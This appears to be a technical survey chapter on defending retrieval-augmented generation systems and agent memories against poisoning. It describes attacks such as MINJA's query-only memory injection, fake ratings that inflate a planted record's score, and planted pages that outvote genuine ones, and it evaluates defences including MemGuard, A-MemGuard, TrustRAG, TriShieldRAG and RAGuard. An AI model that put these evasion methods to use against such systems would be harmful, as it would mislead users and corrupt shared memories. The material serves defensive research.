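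The experiments rarely included an attacker who could respond to the defence. Leake and Whitehead's system estimated the ages of abalone, and nobody tried to mislead it. Spammers do adapt to filters, but tests on a fixed collection of emails can't capture this. The error rates from such tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle an attacker who plants two matching pages to pass the coverage check.

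An attacker could also copy the shop's whole returns policy and change only the rule for one unusual lamp. The page would lead to correct answers on nearly every test question. It would enter a liability set only if a question were about that lamp, and two hundred questions are unlikely to include one. The evidence would then have to come from customers who notice the error, and some of their reports may be false, as with RAGOrigin.

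## Agent memory: tagging stored records by the results of using them

The lamp shop needs a list of approved answers before it can work out which pages cause errors. An agent, which is a language model that completes tasks in several steps with tools such as a database or a web browser, can sometimes collect evidence about its stored records while it works. Many agents save a record of each request and what they did about it. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves the closest records and uses them as examples. If the system then learns whether the new task succeeded, it can add that result to each retrieved record's outcome tag, a quality score that changes with use.

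An agent's memory is therefore a case base that the agent writes itself, mistakes included.

### How one wrong record produces more

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for adding and deleting memory records in three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on internet-connected devices from their network traffic. In most tests the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each started with 100 to 180 records in memory and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

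The more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but the agent also tends to repeat errors in stored outputs. It may then save the new attempt too, so the next similar request can retrieve two wrong examples.

To measure this effect, the researchers ran AgentDriver a second time, replacing each stored path with the correct one. The gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked when it saved every attempt, but gradually closed when it saved only attempts close to the correct path.

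The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully under four rules for saving attempts.

| What the agent saves | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

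Saving everything was no better than saving nothing, and clearly worse for two of the agents. The last row shows what a perfect grader could achieve. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, but they simulated the grader by comparing each attempt with the known answer. Real human graders would make mistakes and would not have time to check every task.

### Deleting records by their results

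Xiong and colleagues also tested a simple outcome tag. Once an agent has used a record at least five times, the system averages the results of those tasks and deletes the record if

(1/n) Σ uᵢ ≤ β

where n is the number of uses, uᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and β is a limit such as 0.7. For AgentDriver, the rule averages the distance from the correct path instead. A second rule deletes records that the agent has hardly used during the last 200 or 300 tasks.

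| Grader and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers, deletion by results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Correct answers, both rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model, deletion by results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Language model, both rules | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

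When results were graded against correct answers, deleting records by their results helped all three agents. Using both rules together shrank the memories from around 1,000 records to 248, 323 and 82, but CIC-IoT Agent lost nearly all of its gain and AgentDriver did slightly worse than with no deletion. When a language model graded the results instead, deletion by results lowered the success rate of two agents. CIC-IoT Agent's success rate was well below the 60.3% it had reached without saving any records.

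The paper's formula for the combined rule deletes a record only if it fails both tests. That should remove fewer records than either test alone, but the combined rule left the smallest memories, so the experiments probably deleted records that failed at least one test.

Many of the deleted records may have been correct. Their stored requests were as similar to the new requests as those in the surviving records, but the agent's new outputs had little in common with the stored outputs. A correct record can be a poor example for a task that only looks similar, much as a true document about the wrong year can mislead a generator. An outcome tag can expose both incorrect records and correct ones that don't suit the task, because it depends only on the results of using them.

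### The arithmetic of a tag

The average in this rule is unreliable after only a few uses, since one success gives a new record a perfect score. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by waiting for five uses. Another way is to estimate a record's quality from s successes in n uses as

quality = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

This formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. Their influence fades as real results accumulate.

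| Successes and uses | Simple average | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

A retriever could multiply this estimate by a record's similarity to the request. But if most tasks succeed, older records will score about 0.9 and new ones will start at 0.5, so the agent may never retrieve new records and learn which are good. The system could start new records at the average success rate, but planted records would then start there too. It would be safer to test new records in second answers that users don't see, as IB3 does with its untrusted examples.

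### Five records and one failure

Tagging becomes harder when an agent retrieves several records at once. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant retrieves five saved conversations about returns. Four correctly give customers 30 days, one gives them 7, and the assistant answers "7 days". The result shows that the answer was wrong, but not which record caused the error.

The simplest solution is to add a failure to all five tags. Xiong and colleagues' rule does this, since each record's average includes every task that used it. Another is to leave out each record in turn, as in building a liability set, and add the failure only to the tag of a record whose removal corrects the answer. This table compares the two after ten such failures, assuming the assistant always retrieves the same five records.

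| Record | Before | Equal blame | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four good records | 9 of 10: 0.83 | 9 of 20: 0.45 | 9 of 10: 0.83 |
| The bad record | unused: 0.50 | 0 of 10: 0.08 | 0 of 10: 0.08 |

Equal blame ranks the bad record last, but it also pushes the good ones below a record the assistant has never used. The damage is smaller if the assistant often uses the good records without the bad one. With another 30 successes each, they would recover to 0.77. But records on the same narrow subject tend to appear together, so a planted record about returns would mostly damage the tags of the genuine records it competes with.

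The removal test avoids this damage but needs five extra runs per failure. As with documents, it fails when two bad records support the same answer, and testing every pair would take ten more runs. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one changed answer may be due to chance.

Repeating an agent's task can have side effects, such as a second refund. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores a saved copy of the agent's environment and runs the task twice from the same point, once with the original record and once with a version whose instructions a language model has rewritten as neutral text. For example, if a file clean-up deletes project files only in the run with the original record, *ExpGuard* attributes the deletion to that record. It treats a run with an unclear result as unknown, never as evidence that the record is safe.

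ExpGuard trains a predictor on these paired runs and uses it to estimate the risk of each retrieved record before the agent sees it. Only the record being tested differs between the two runs, so if two planted records support the same action, each could still hide the other's effect.

### Keeping a failure as a warning

A failed attempt can be useful if the agent knows that it failed. Yin and Leake (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*. For each new question, their system retrieves the most similar earlier question, the model's answer to it, and a note of whether that answer was correct.

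With single feedback, the model learns only whether its answer was right. If it was wrong, the model writes an explanation of the mistake, and the system saves the whole exchange. With double feedback, a model that answers wrongly gets a second try, and the system saves the exchange only if one of the two answers is correct. Only first answers count toward the accuracy figures.

Yin and Leake tested six models on 1,985 school-level questions in history, science and mathematics. Single feedback raised accuracy in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The largest gain was for phi-4, a small open-weight model whose accuracy in mathematics rose from 78.8% to 90.9%. Double feedback was significantly better than single feedback in three combinations and slightly worse in six.

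Even correctly labelled records caused some new errors. Double feedback helped gpt-4.1-nano answer 23 of the history questions that it had missed without a memory. Its total rose by only 11, so it must also have missed 12 that it had answered correctly without one.

The baseline used no earlier question, so some of the gains may come from seeing a related worked example rather than from the feedback. The feedback came from the benchmark's answer key, so the experiment does not show what happens when some of the feedback is false.

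*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also keeps failures, but shows them to the agent as warnings, separate from its examples. After each task, a language model scores whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps worked, and whether the lesson applies more widely. These scores stay with the record permanently and affect how often the agent retrieves it, whether it prevails over conflicting records, and when the system archives it.

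In tests with four models on four sets of computer tasks, MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. Its lead over ReasoningBank, the best earlier system in the comparison, was at most 7.9 percentage points. A version that used the scores only to accept or reject each record, then discarded them, always did worse than the full system. This is the most direct evidence that keeping a lasting tag on each record improves results beyond checking it before storage.

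### When a past success no longer applies

A high tag shows that a record worked before, but the facts may have changed since. Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CORTEX*, set strict conditions for reusing a past result without working it out again:

- The record is still active, and the program that checked it is still trusted.
- The same sources and rules apply, in exactly the same versions, and so do any tools that matter.
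- The date falls within the period that the result covers.
- The type of task and every fact that decided the result are the same.
- The result passes the current checks on its sources and output.

If a condition fails, CORTEX tries to adapt the old reasoning and check each changed step. If that doesn't work, it works out a new answer or passes the case to a person. A saved answer of "60 days" would fail this check as soon as the lamp shop replaced its 2023 policy, even if it had been correct for many earlier customers.

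Keerthana and Gupta tested exact reuse on 1,000 synthetic cases about changing medical guidelines and insurance rules, and all the results matched the expected ones. Without the check on expiry dates, the results matched in only 409 of 500 medical cases and 399 of 500 insurance cases. Reuse reduced rule evaluations by more than 60%, but the answers came no faster because checking the conditions took so long.

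The expected results and the system relied on the same interpretation of the sources, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software is consistent. In a separate review, the source texts fully supported only 464 of the medical cases and 334 of the insurance cases. The method also needs software that can list every fact that decided an answer, which is realistic for an eligibility rule but much harder for an open question. A planted page would meet all the conditions once the system had accepted it as a source.

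### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

An attacker may not need write access to an agent's memory, because the agent writes the records itself. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared by all users. The attacker sends a series of requests that lead the agent to accept a false link between two things, such as two patients' files, and to save it as part of its own reasoning. The saved requests end up looking ordinary, so the agent retrieves them when another user asks about the first patient, and may then return the second patient's prescriptions.

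The team tested EHRAgent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false reasoning, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led the agent to repeat it. Performance on other tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points for the first two agents. It fell by 10 points for the exam agent, probably because about two of the five records it retrieved were planted even when the question was unrelated to the attack.

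The shopping agent's result is the most worrying for outcome tags. This agent saves only tasks with a satisfactory result, yet the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. In the researchers' model of such systems, the user who makes a request also judges the result, so an attacker can approve their own planted records.

MINJA also gets around the removal test. The attacker makes 10 or 15 requests about each victim, so the agent often retrieves several planted records that agree.

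Other users' records can weaken the attack. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 69% to 31%, though it stayed above 80% in two other tests. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the original tests used largely idealised settings. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account, but users would no longer benefit from one another's tasks.

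Screening requests with GPT-4o worked unevenly. Prompted to flag anything risky, it caught about 90% of the attack requests to the hospital agent, but only 39% of those to the shopping agent and 32% of those to the exam agent. It also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on one of the hospital agent's two databases.

### A-MemGuard: comparing the reasoning

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) observes that a planted record may look harmless until a particular request makes it dangerous. Its defence, which is unrelated to MemGuard, therefore compares records when the agent uses them. It works out the reasoning each retrieved record would lead to and looks for any that departs from the rest. It saves such reasoning as a lesson in a second memory, which the agent can consult to avoid the same mistake. This is meant to break what *A-MemGuard* describes as a self-reinforcing cycle, in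 which the agent stores each corrupted result as a precedent for the next.

This check, unlike an outcome tag, needs no feedback, so it can work the first time an agent retrieves a planted record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the check stopped over 95% of attacks and reduced task throughput by about 15%.

Like any majority vote, the method depends on most of the retrieved records being genuine. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it fails against an attack that fills the memory with forged records until they form the consensus. It also has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves a single record, as AgentDriver does. The adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case and does not label the record safe. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that the method does not suit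 memories of plain facts, such as a customer's address, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

### False feedback and silence

Anyone who can rate answers can change the tags. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant has two records, a good one with 9 successes in 10 uses and a planted one that is new. Ten false reports of success would raise the planted record's score from 0.50 to 0.92, above the good record's 0.83. Nine false complaints would lower the good record's score below 0.50, ranking it behind any unused record.

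A long history offers some protection against false complaints. A record with 90 successes in 100 uses would fall below 0.50 only after 81 false complaints. But the same history would also keep the record's score high after the returns policy changed, so the shop would still need to reset the tag then, as with IB3's counts. The shop could also count only one rating per confirmed purchase, so that an attacker would have to buy a lamp for each false rating.

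Missing ratings can distort a record's score as much as dishonest ones. Suppose the assistant uses a false record to tell 100 customers that they have 7 days, and only two complain. If the system counts the other 98 conversations as successes, the record scores 99/102, or 0.97. If it counts only the two complaints, the record scores 1/4, or 0.25. A system should therefore treat a missing rating as unknown, as ExpGuard does with unclear results. That leaves very few ratings, and people with a complaint may be more likely to send one, which would make good records look worse than they are.

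An attacker can also escape a bad score by getting the same claim into a new record. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested this against trust scores based on a record's content. The attackers had the agent summarise the planted claim, had a tool repeat it, or added other material that appeared to confirm it. These methods got past the scores 68% of the time. The test did not include outcome tags, but they have a similar weakness. A summary of a record with a score of 0.08 would start at 0.50 unless the system noted where it came from.

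### Records that fail only on rare questions

A planted record that is false only about one rare lamp, like the copied returns policy described earlier, can get an excellent tag from accurately reported results. If one request in 200 concerns that lamp, five customers receive a wrong answer in 1,000 uses, but the record still scores 0.99 because the other 995 uses succeed.

Separate tags for each kind of request would expose the problem. For requests about the rare lamp alone, the record has no successes in five uses and a score of 0.14. But someone has to choose that category before knowing which requests the record fails on, and narrow categories take much longer to collect results. ExpGuard similarly estimates a record's risk for the current task instead of giving it one permanent score.

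Some planted records are used too rarely to be judged by their results. Under Xiong and colleagues' rule, a record that misleads its only two users stays in the memory because it has fewer than five uses. Their other rule, which deletes rarely used records, would probably remove it, but would also remove the shop's only repair record for a rare 1960s lamp.

### Graders that share the model's mistakes

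Staff can't check every task, so most systems use a language model as the grader. EHRAgent's grader was the weakest in Xiong and colleagues' tests because it relied only on the agent's own signal that it had finished. It approved about 1,780 attempts, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,030 of the saved attempts were wrong.

This poor grader still raised accuracy to 31.4%, from 13.0% when everything was saved, perhaps because it rejected attempts that had obviously failed. Using it to delete records was riskier because, as Xiong and colleagues explain, a language model without specialist knowledge can misjudge results and remove good examples.

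Random grading errors are less serious than errors the grader shares with the agent. Suppose a good record leads to correct answers 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and the grader reverses a random 30% of its verdicts. The good record will appear to succeed 66% of the time and the bad one 42%, so with enough uses the system can still tell them apart. But if a false record says customers have 60 days to return a lamp, and the grader uses the same wrong figure, it will approve that answer every time, and more uses will only raise the record's score. Keerthana and Gupta warn of the same problem in CORTEX, where the program that checks an answer can misread a rule in the same way as the program that produced it.

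MemGuard's results show that a language model can be a useful grader in some settings. MemGuard's grader could use evidence from outside the model, such as error messages, test results and confirmations on web pages. The lamp shop gets similar evidence when its returns desk accepts or refuses a lamp. That evidence arrives weeks after the answer, but it doesn't depend on any model's assessment.

### Would tags work on ordinary documents?

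All these experiments used records that an agent had written about its own tasks. None attached outcome tags to the manuals, policies or web pages of an ordinary document store, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this. The gains that Xiong and colleagues measured may not carry over to such documents, because an agent copies a past attempt far more directly than a generator copies a page, and a page usually covers many more subjects than a record.

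Collecting enough results would also take longer. Suppose a store holds 100,000 documents and answers 1,000 questions a day, using five documents for each. The average document is used once every 20 days and needs 200 days to reach ten uses. If users rate 8% of the answers, ten rated uses take almost seven years. Popular documents would reach ten rated uses much sooner, while most others would stay close to 0.50.

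A company trying outcome tags could therefore start with the pages it retrieves most often, because their results arrive quickly and their errors affect the most people. At first it could record the tags without using them in ranking. Staff could then check whether the pages with low scores were outdated or false, or had only been retrieved alongside one that was.

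## Layered defences and side-by-side tests

Most of the defences described so far have been tested only against attacks and in settings that their own designers chose. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. They used Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as the generator, retrieved five documents per question, chose 100 target questions for each type of attack, and averaged the results of five runs.

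Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a particular false answer. The other six are meant to make it reply that it doesn't know, either to chosen questions or to any question containing a trigger. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions for two attacks of each kind. JamInject plants a command to refuse, and JamOracle plants text that a language model wrote to provoke a refusal.

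| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | JamInject | JamOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 83% | 88% | 97% |
| Perplexity check | 60% | 89% | 85% | 88% |
| Check for long embedding vectors | 61% | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 7% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 8% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 53% | 11% |
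| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did better than RobustRAG against planted documents meant to make the model refuse to answer, but worse against those meant to make it give false answers. Both let the generator use its own knowledge, and a planted refusal offers no answer that competes with that knowledge.

TrustRAG had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four columns and was one percentage point behind InstructRAG in the JamOracle column, but it also reduced accuracy when the retrieved documents were genuine. The Phantom results show this effect because Phantom texts almost never reached the top five in this test. Accuracy there was 99% with no defence and 82% with TrustRAG. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that TrustRAG's first stage often removed all five documents even when all were genuine.

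The test also suited TrustRAG, whose first stage catches groups of planted texts but mostly misses single ones. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that the researchers planted five texts per question even for CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one.

The ranking of the attacks changed too. The researchers made richer versions of each store by adding, for each target question, five or 30 texts that supported the correct answer. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with no defence.

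| Correct texts added per question | 0 | 5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (forced refusal) | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| Planted command to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |

Five texts per question add only 500 documents to a store of 2.68 million, so the store's growth explains little of the change. The new texts compete with the planted ones for the same five retrieval places. CorruptRAG, which several of the same researchers designed, held up best.

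A company could likewise write several pages for each common question. However, the added texts began with the exact target question, and a company could do that only for questions it expected. Adding pages also conflicts with TrustRAG, whose accuracy fell most in the richer stores.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attacks on six more elaborate RAG designs, and many planted texts worked without modification. FLARE resisted well because it lets the model answer first and retrieves documents only if the model assigns that answer a low probability. This helps with well-known facts, but for the lamp shop's returns policy, FLARE would either retrieve documents as usual or accept the model's confident guess.

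### Why rates from separate papers cannot be ranked

With no defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets in its designers' test, 98% in the TrustRAG study and 62% in this benchmark. All three tests used five planted texts and k = 5. A defence that left a success rate of 60% would look useful in the first two tests but would lower the rate by only two percentage points in the third.

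Part of the gap came from the model that wrote the planted texts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 for this step, the attack's success rate rose from 62% to 84% against the same generator. They kept GPT-4o-mini for the main test because it cost about $10 per question collection, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1.

The similarity formula mattered even more for Phantom. The attack never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity, but it succeeded 97% of the time with the inner product, which also gives higher scores to longer embedding vectors. Testing only one of these formulas would give a misleading picture of how dangerous Phantom is.

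The choice of generator can also mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted commands to give a false answer 65% of the time, while nine other models from 2024 and 2025 did so 83% to 94% of the time. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, which contains no commands, Claude did slightly worse (56%) than GPT-4o (54%).

A company choosing between defences has to test them all on its own store, with the same planted texts and the same scoring, and also measure accuracy on ordinary questions. Reductions in attack success rate from separate tests aren't a fair comparison, because a weak attack leaves little to reduce.

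### When three checks miss as much as one

A company might combine several defences, hoping that each catches what the others miss. If three checks each miss 20% of planted documents, together they miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same documents.

In general,

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

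where the vertical bar means "given that". This table follows 1,000 planted documents through the three checks.

| Planted documents left | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After check 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After check 2 | 40 | 150 | 200 |
| After check 3 | 8 | 135 | 200 |

In all three columns, each check could miss exactly 20% when tested alone, so a defender cannot tell which column applies by testing the checks separately. To find out, the defender has to run the second check on the documents that got past the first. An attacker who knows the checks will also look for documents that all of them miss, which pushes the result towards the last column.

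Adding checks also increases false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless documents and their errors are independent, a system that removes any document flagged by at least one check loses about 14% of the harmless ones.

### TriShieldRAG: three layers that failed together

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built three checks that they expected to protect one another.

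The first layer screens each document before it enters the knowledge store. It scores the document for repetitive wording and signs of an attack, such as a copied target question, and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or more. A real system would need a list of expected questions to detect copied ones.

After retrieval, the second layer gives each document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 · source + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

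Consistency measures how much of a document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. The system drops documents that score below 0.35.

In the third layer, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes the result of a second vote. A question can therefore take six model calls instead of one.

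The researchers used the published PoisonedRAG texts, five per question. They then repeated the test without the copied question at the start of each text and with an ordinary title on each document. The table shows attack success rates.

| | Natural Questions, original texts | Natural Questions, altered texts | HotpotQA, original texts | HotpotQA, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
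| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

The first layer produced nearly all of the protection against the original texts. Each scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score the layer blocks, and that whole score came from the copied question. The layer missed all 500 altered texts in each of the three collections the researchers checked.

The other two layers did not make up for this. With the altered texts, TriShieldRAG did 6 percentage points worse than no defence on Natural Questions and 1 point better on HotpotQA. The researchers did not test the second and third layers separately, so the effect of each is unknown. Mohanty and colleagues say the attacker loses nothing by altering the texts, but on Natural Questions the alteration lowered the attack's success rate against an undefended system by 23 points.

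The blind spot named in the paper's title is that the second and third layers rely on the same retrieved documents. Suppose the lamp shop's retriever returns the current policy, a page about delivery and three planted pages that give customers 7 days. The planted pages share much of their wording, so they get high consistency scores, while the policy gets a low one. If the three models disagree, the system may discard the policy as untrustworthy, and the second vote then goes to "7 days".

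To measure this effect, the researchers bypassed the first layer and fixed the number of planted documents among the five. They ran each setting once, on 100 questions.

| Planted documents among five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer given | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| Average agreement among the models | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The models agreed with each other most often in the cases where their answers were almost always wrong. On some questions with mixed evidence, Claude answered correctly but the two smaller models outvoted it. Even with no planted documents, the third layer removed a genuine document for 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently and the system counted this as disagreement.

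Planted documents began to get higher consistency scores than genuine ones when they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions (about one document in five), 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the score to fail once planted documents formed a majority.

The source score should have helped, since the researchers labelled the planted documents as coming from a bad source, an advantage no real defender would have. But the genuine documents had only the neutral score for unknown sources. A company could give its signed pages the full source score, which alone would keep them above the second layer's limit, but the test includes no such pages.

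Using models from three companies did not make the votes independent, because all the models read the same documents. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG's approach of producing one answer per document is sounder.

### RAGuard: retraining the retriever and removing each document

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine two layers that use different evidence. The first trains the retriever to rank genuine passages above false versions that a language model wrote. For a question q, a genuine passage d⁺ and its false version d⁻, training minimises

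L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is the cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero once the genuine passage leads by 0.2.

The second layer works while the system answers. The generator answers from all k documents, then once more with each document left out. Each document gets the score

A = (1 − s′) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH)

where s′ is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the document is missing. The system removes the document with the highest score. If a single planted page makes the lamp shop's system answer "7 days", leaving it out changes the answer to "30 days", so that page scores high.

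With k = 5, this takes six model calls per question. A company that runs its own model can process the five repeats as one batch, which saves much of the waiting time.

The table shows the contribution of each layer on Natural Questions when 10% of the question–document pairs had a false version.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Genuine document in the top five | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
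| Neither | 10.1% | 25.9% | 1 |
| Trained retriever | 7.2% | 31.9% | 1 |
| Removal | 0% | 25.9% | 6 |
| Both | 0% | 31.4% | 6 |

The trained retriever's lower attack success rate is probably due to chance. It comes from 69 questions, on which the attack succeeded five times against the trained retriever and seven times against the ordinary one. At the other three poisoning levels (5%, 20% and 30%), more attacks succeeded against the trained retriever. Across all four levels, the published rates correspond to 30 successful attacks with training and 23 without. The trained retriever did find genuine documents more often, but Kumar and colleagues warn that it may have partly memorised the training questions.

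Removing documents stopped every attack in the tests at 10% and 30%. The larger test had only 190 questions, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if the planted document ranked above the genuine one and misled the generator. RAGuard's 0% attack success rate therefore doesn't show that it is safer than TriShieldRAG, which had a rate of 1% against the original texts.

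In the main tests, at most one of the five retrieved documents is planted. Like RAGCharacter's masking, removal can miss planted pages that support the same answer. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's central known weakness and have not yet measured it. The trained retriever would make up for it only if it let no more than one planted page into the top five, and its results give little reason to expect that.

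The method can also remove the best evidence. When nobody has planted anything and only the current policy answers the question, leaving out that policy changes the answer from "30 days" to "I don't know", so the policy gets the highest score.

Groups of planted pages that agree remain the larger problem.

RAGuard's removal step might work better with TrustRAG's first stage, which can catch such groups. Their errors would overlap less than those of TriShieldRAG's last two layers, though none of these studies tested the two together. An attacker could still plant two pages that support the same false answer in very different words. The combination would also remove more harmless pages than either method alone, since TrustRAG tends to remove pages that repeat one another and RAGuard tends to remove the only page with the answer.
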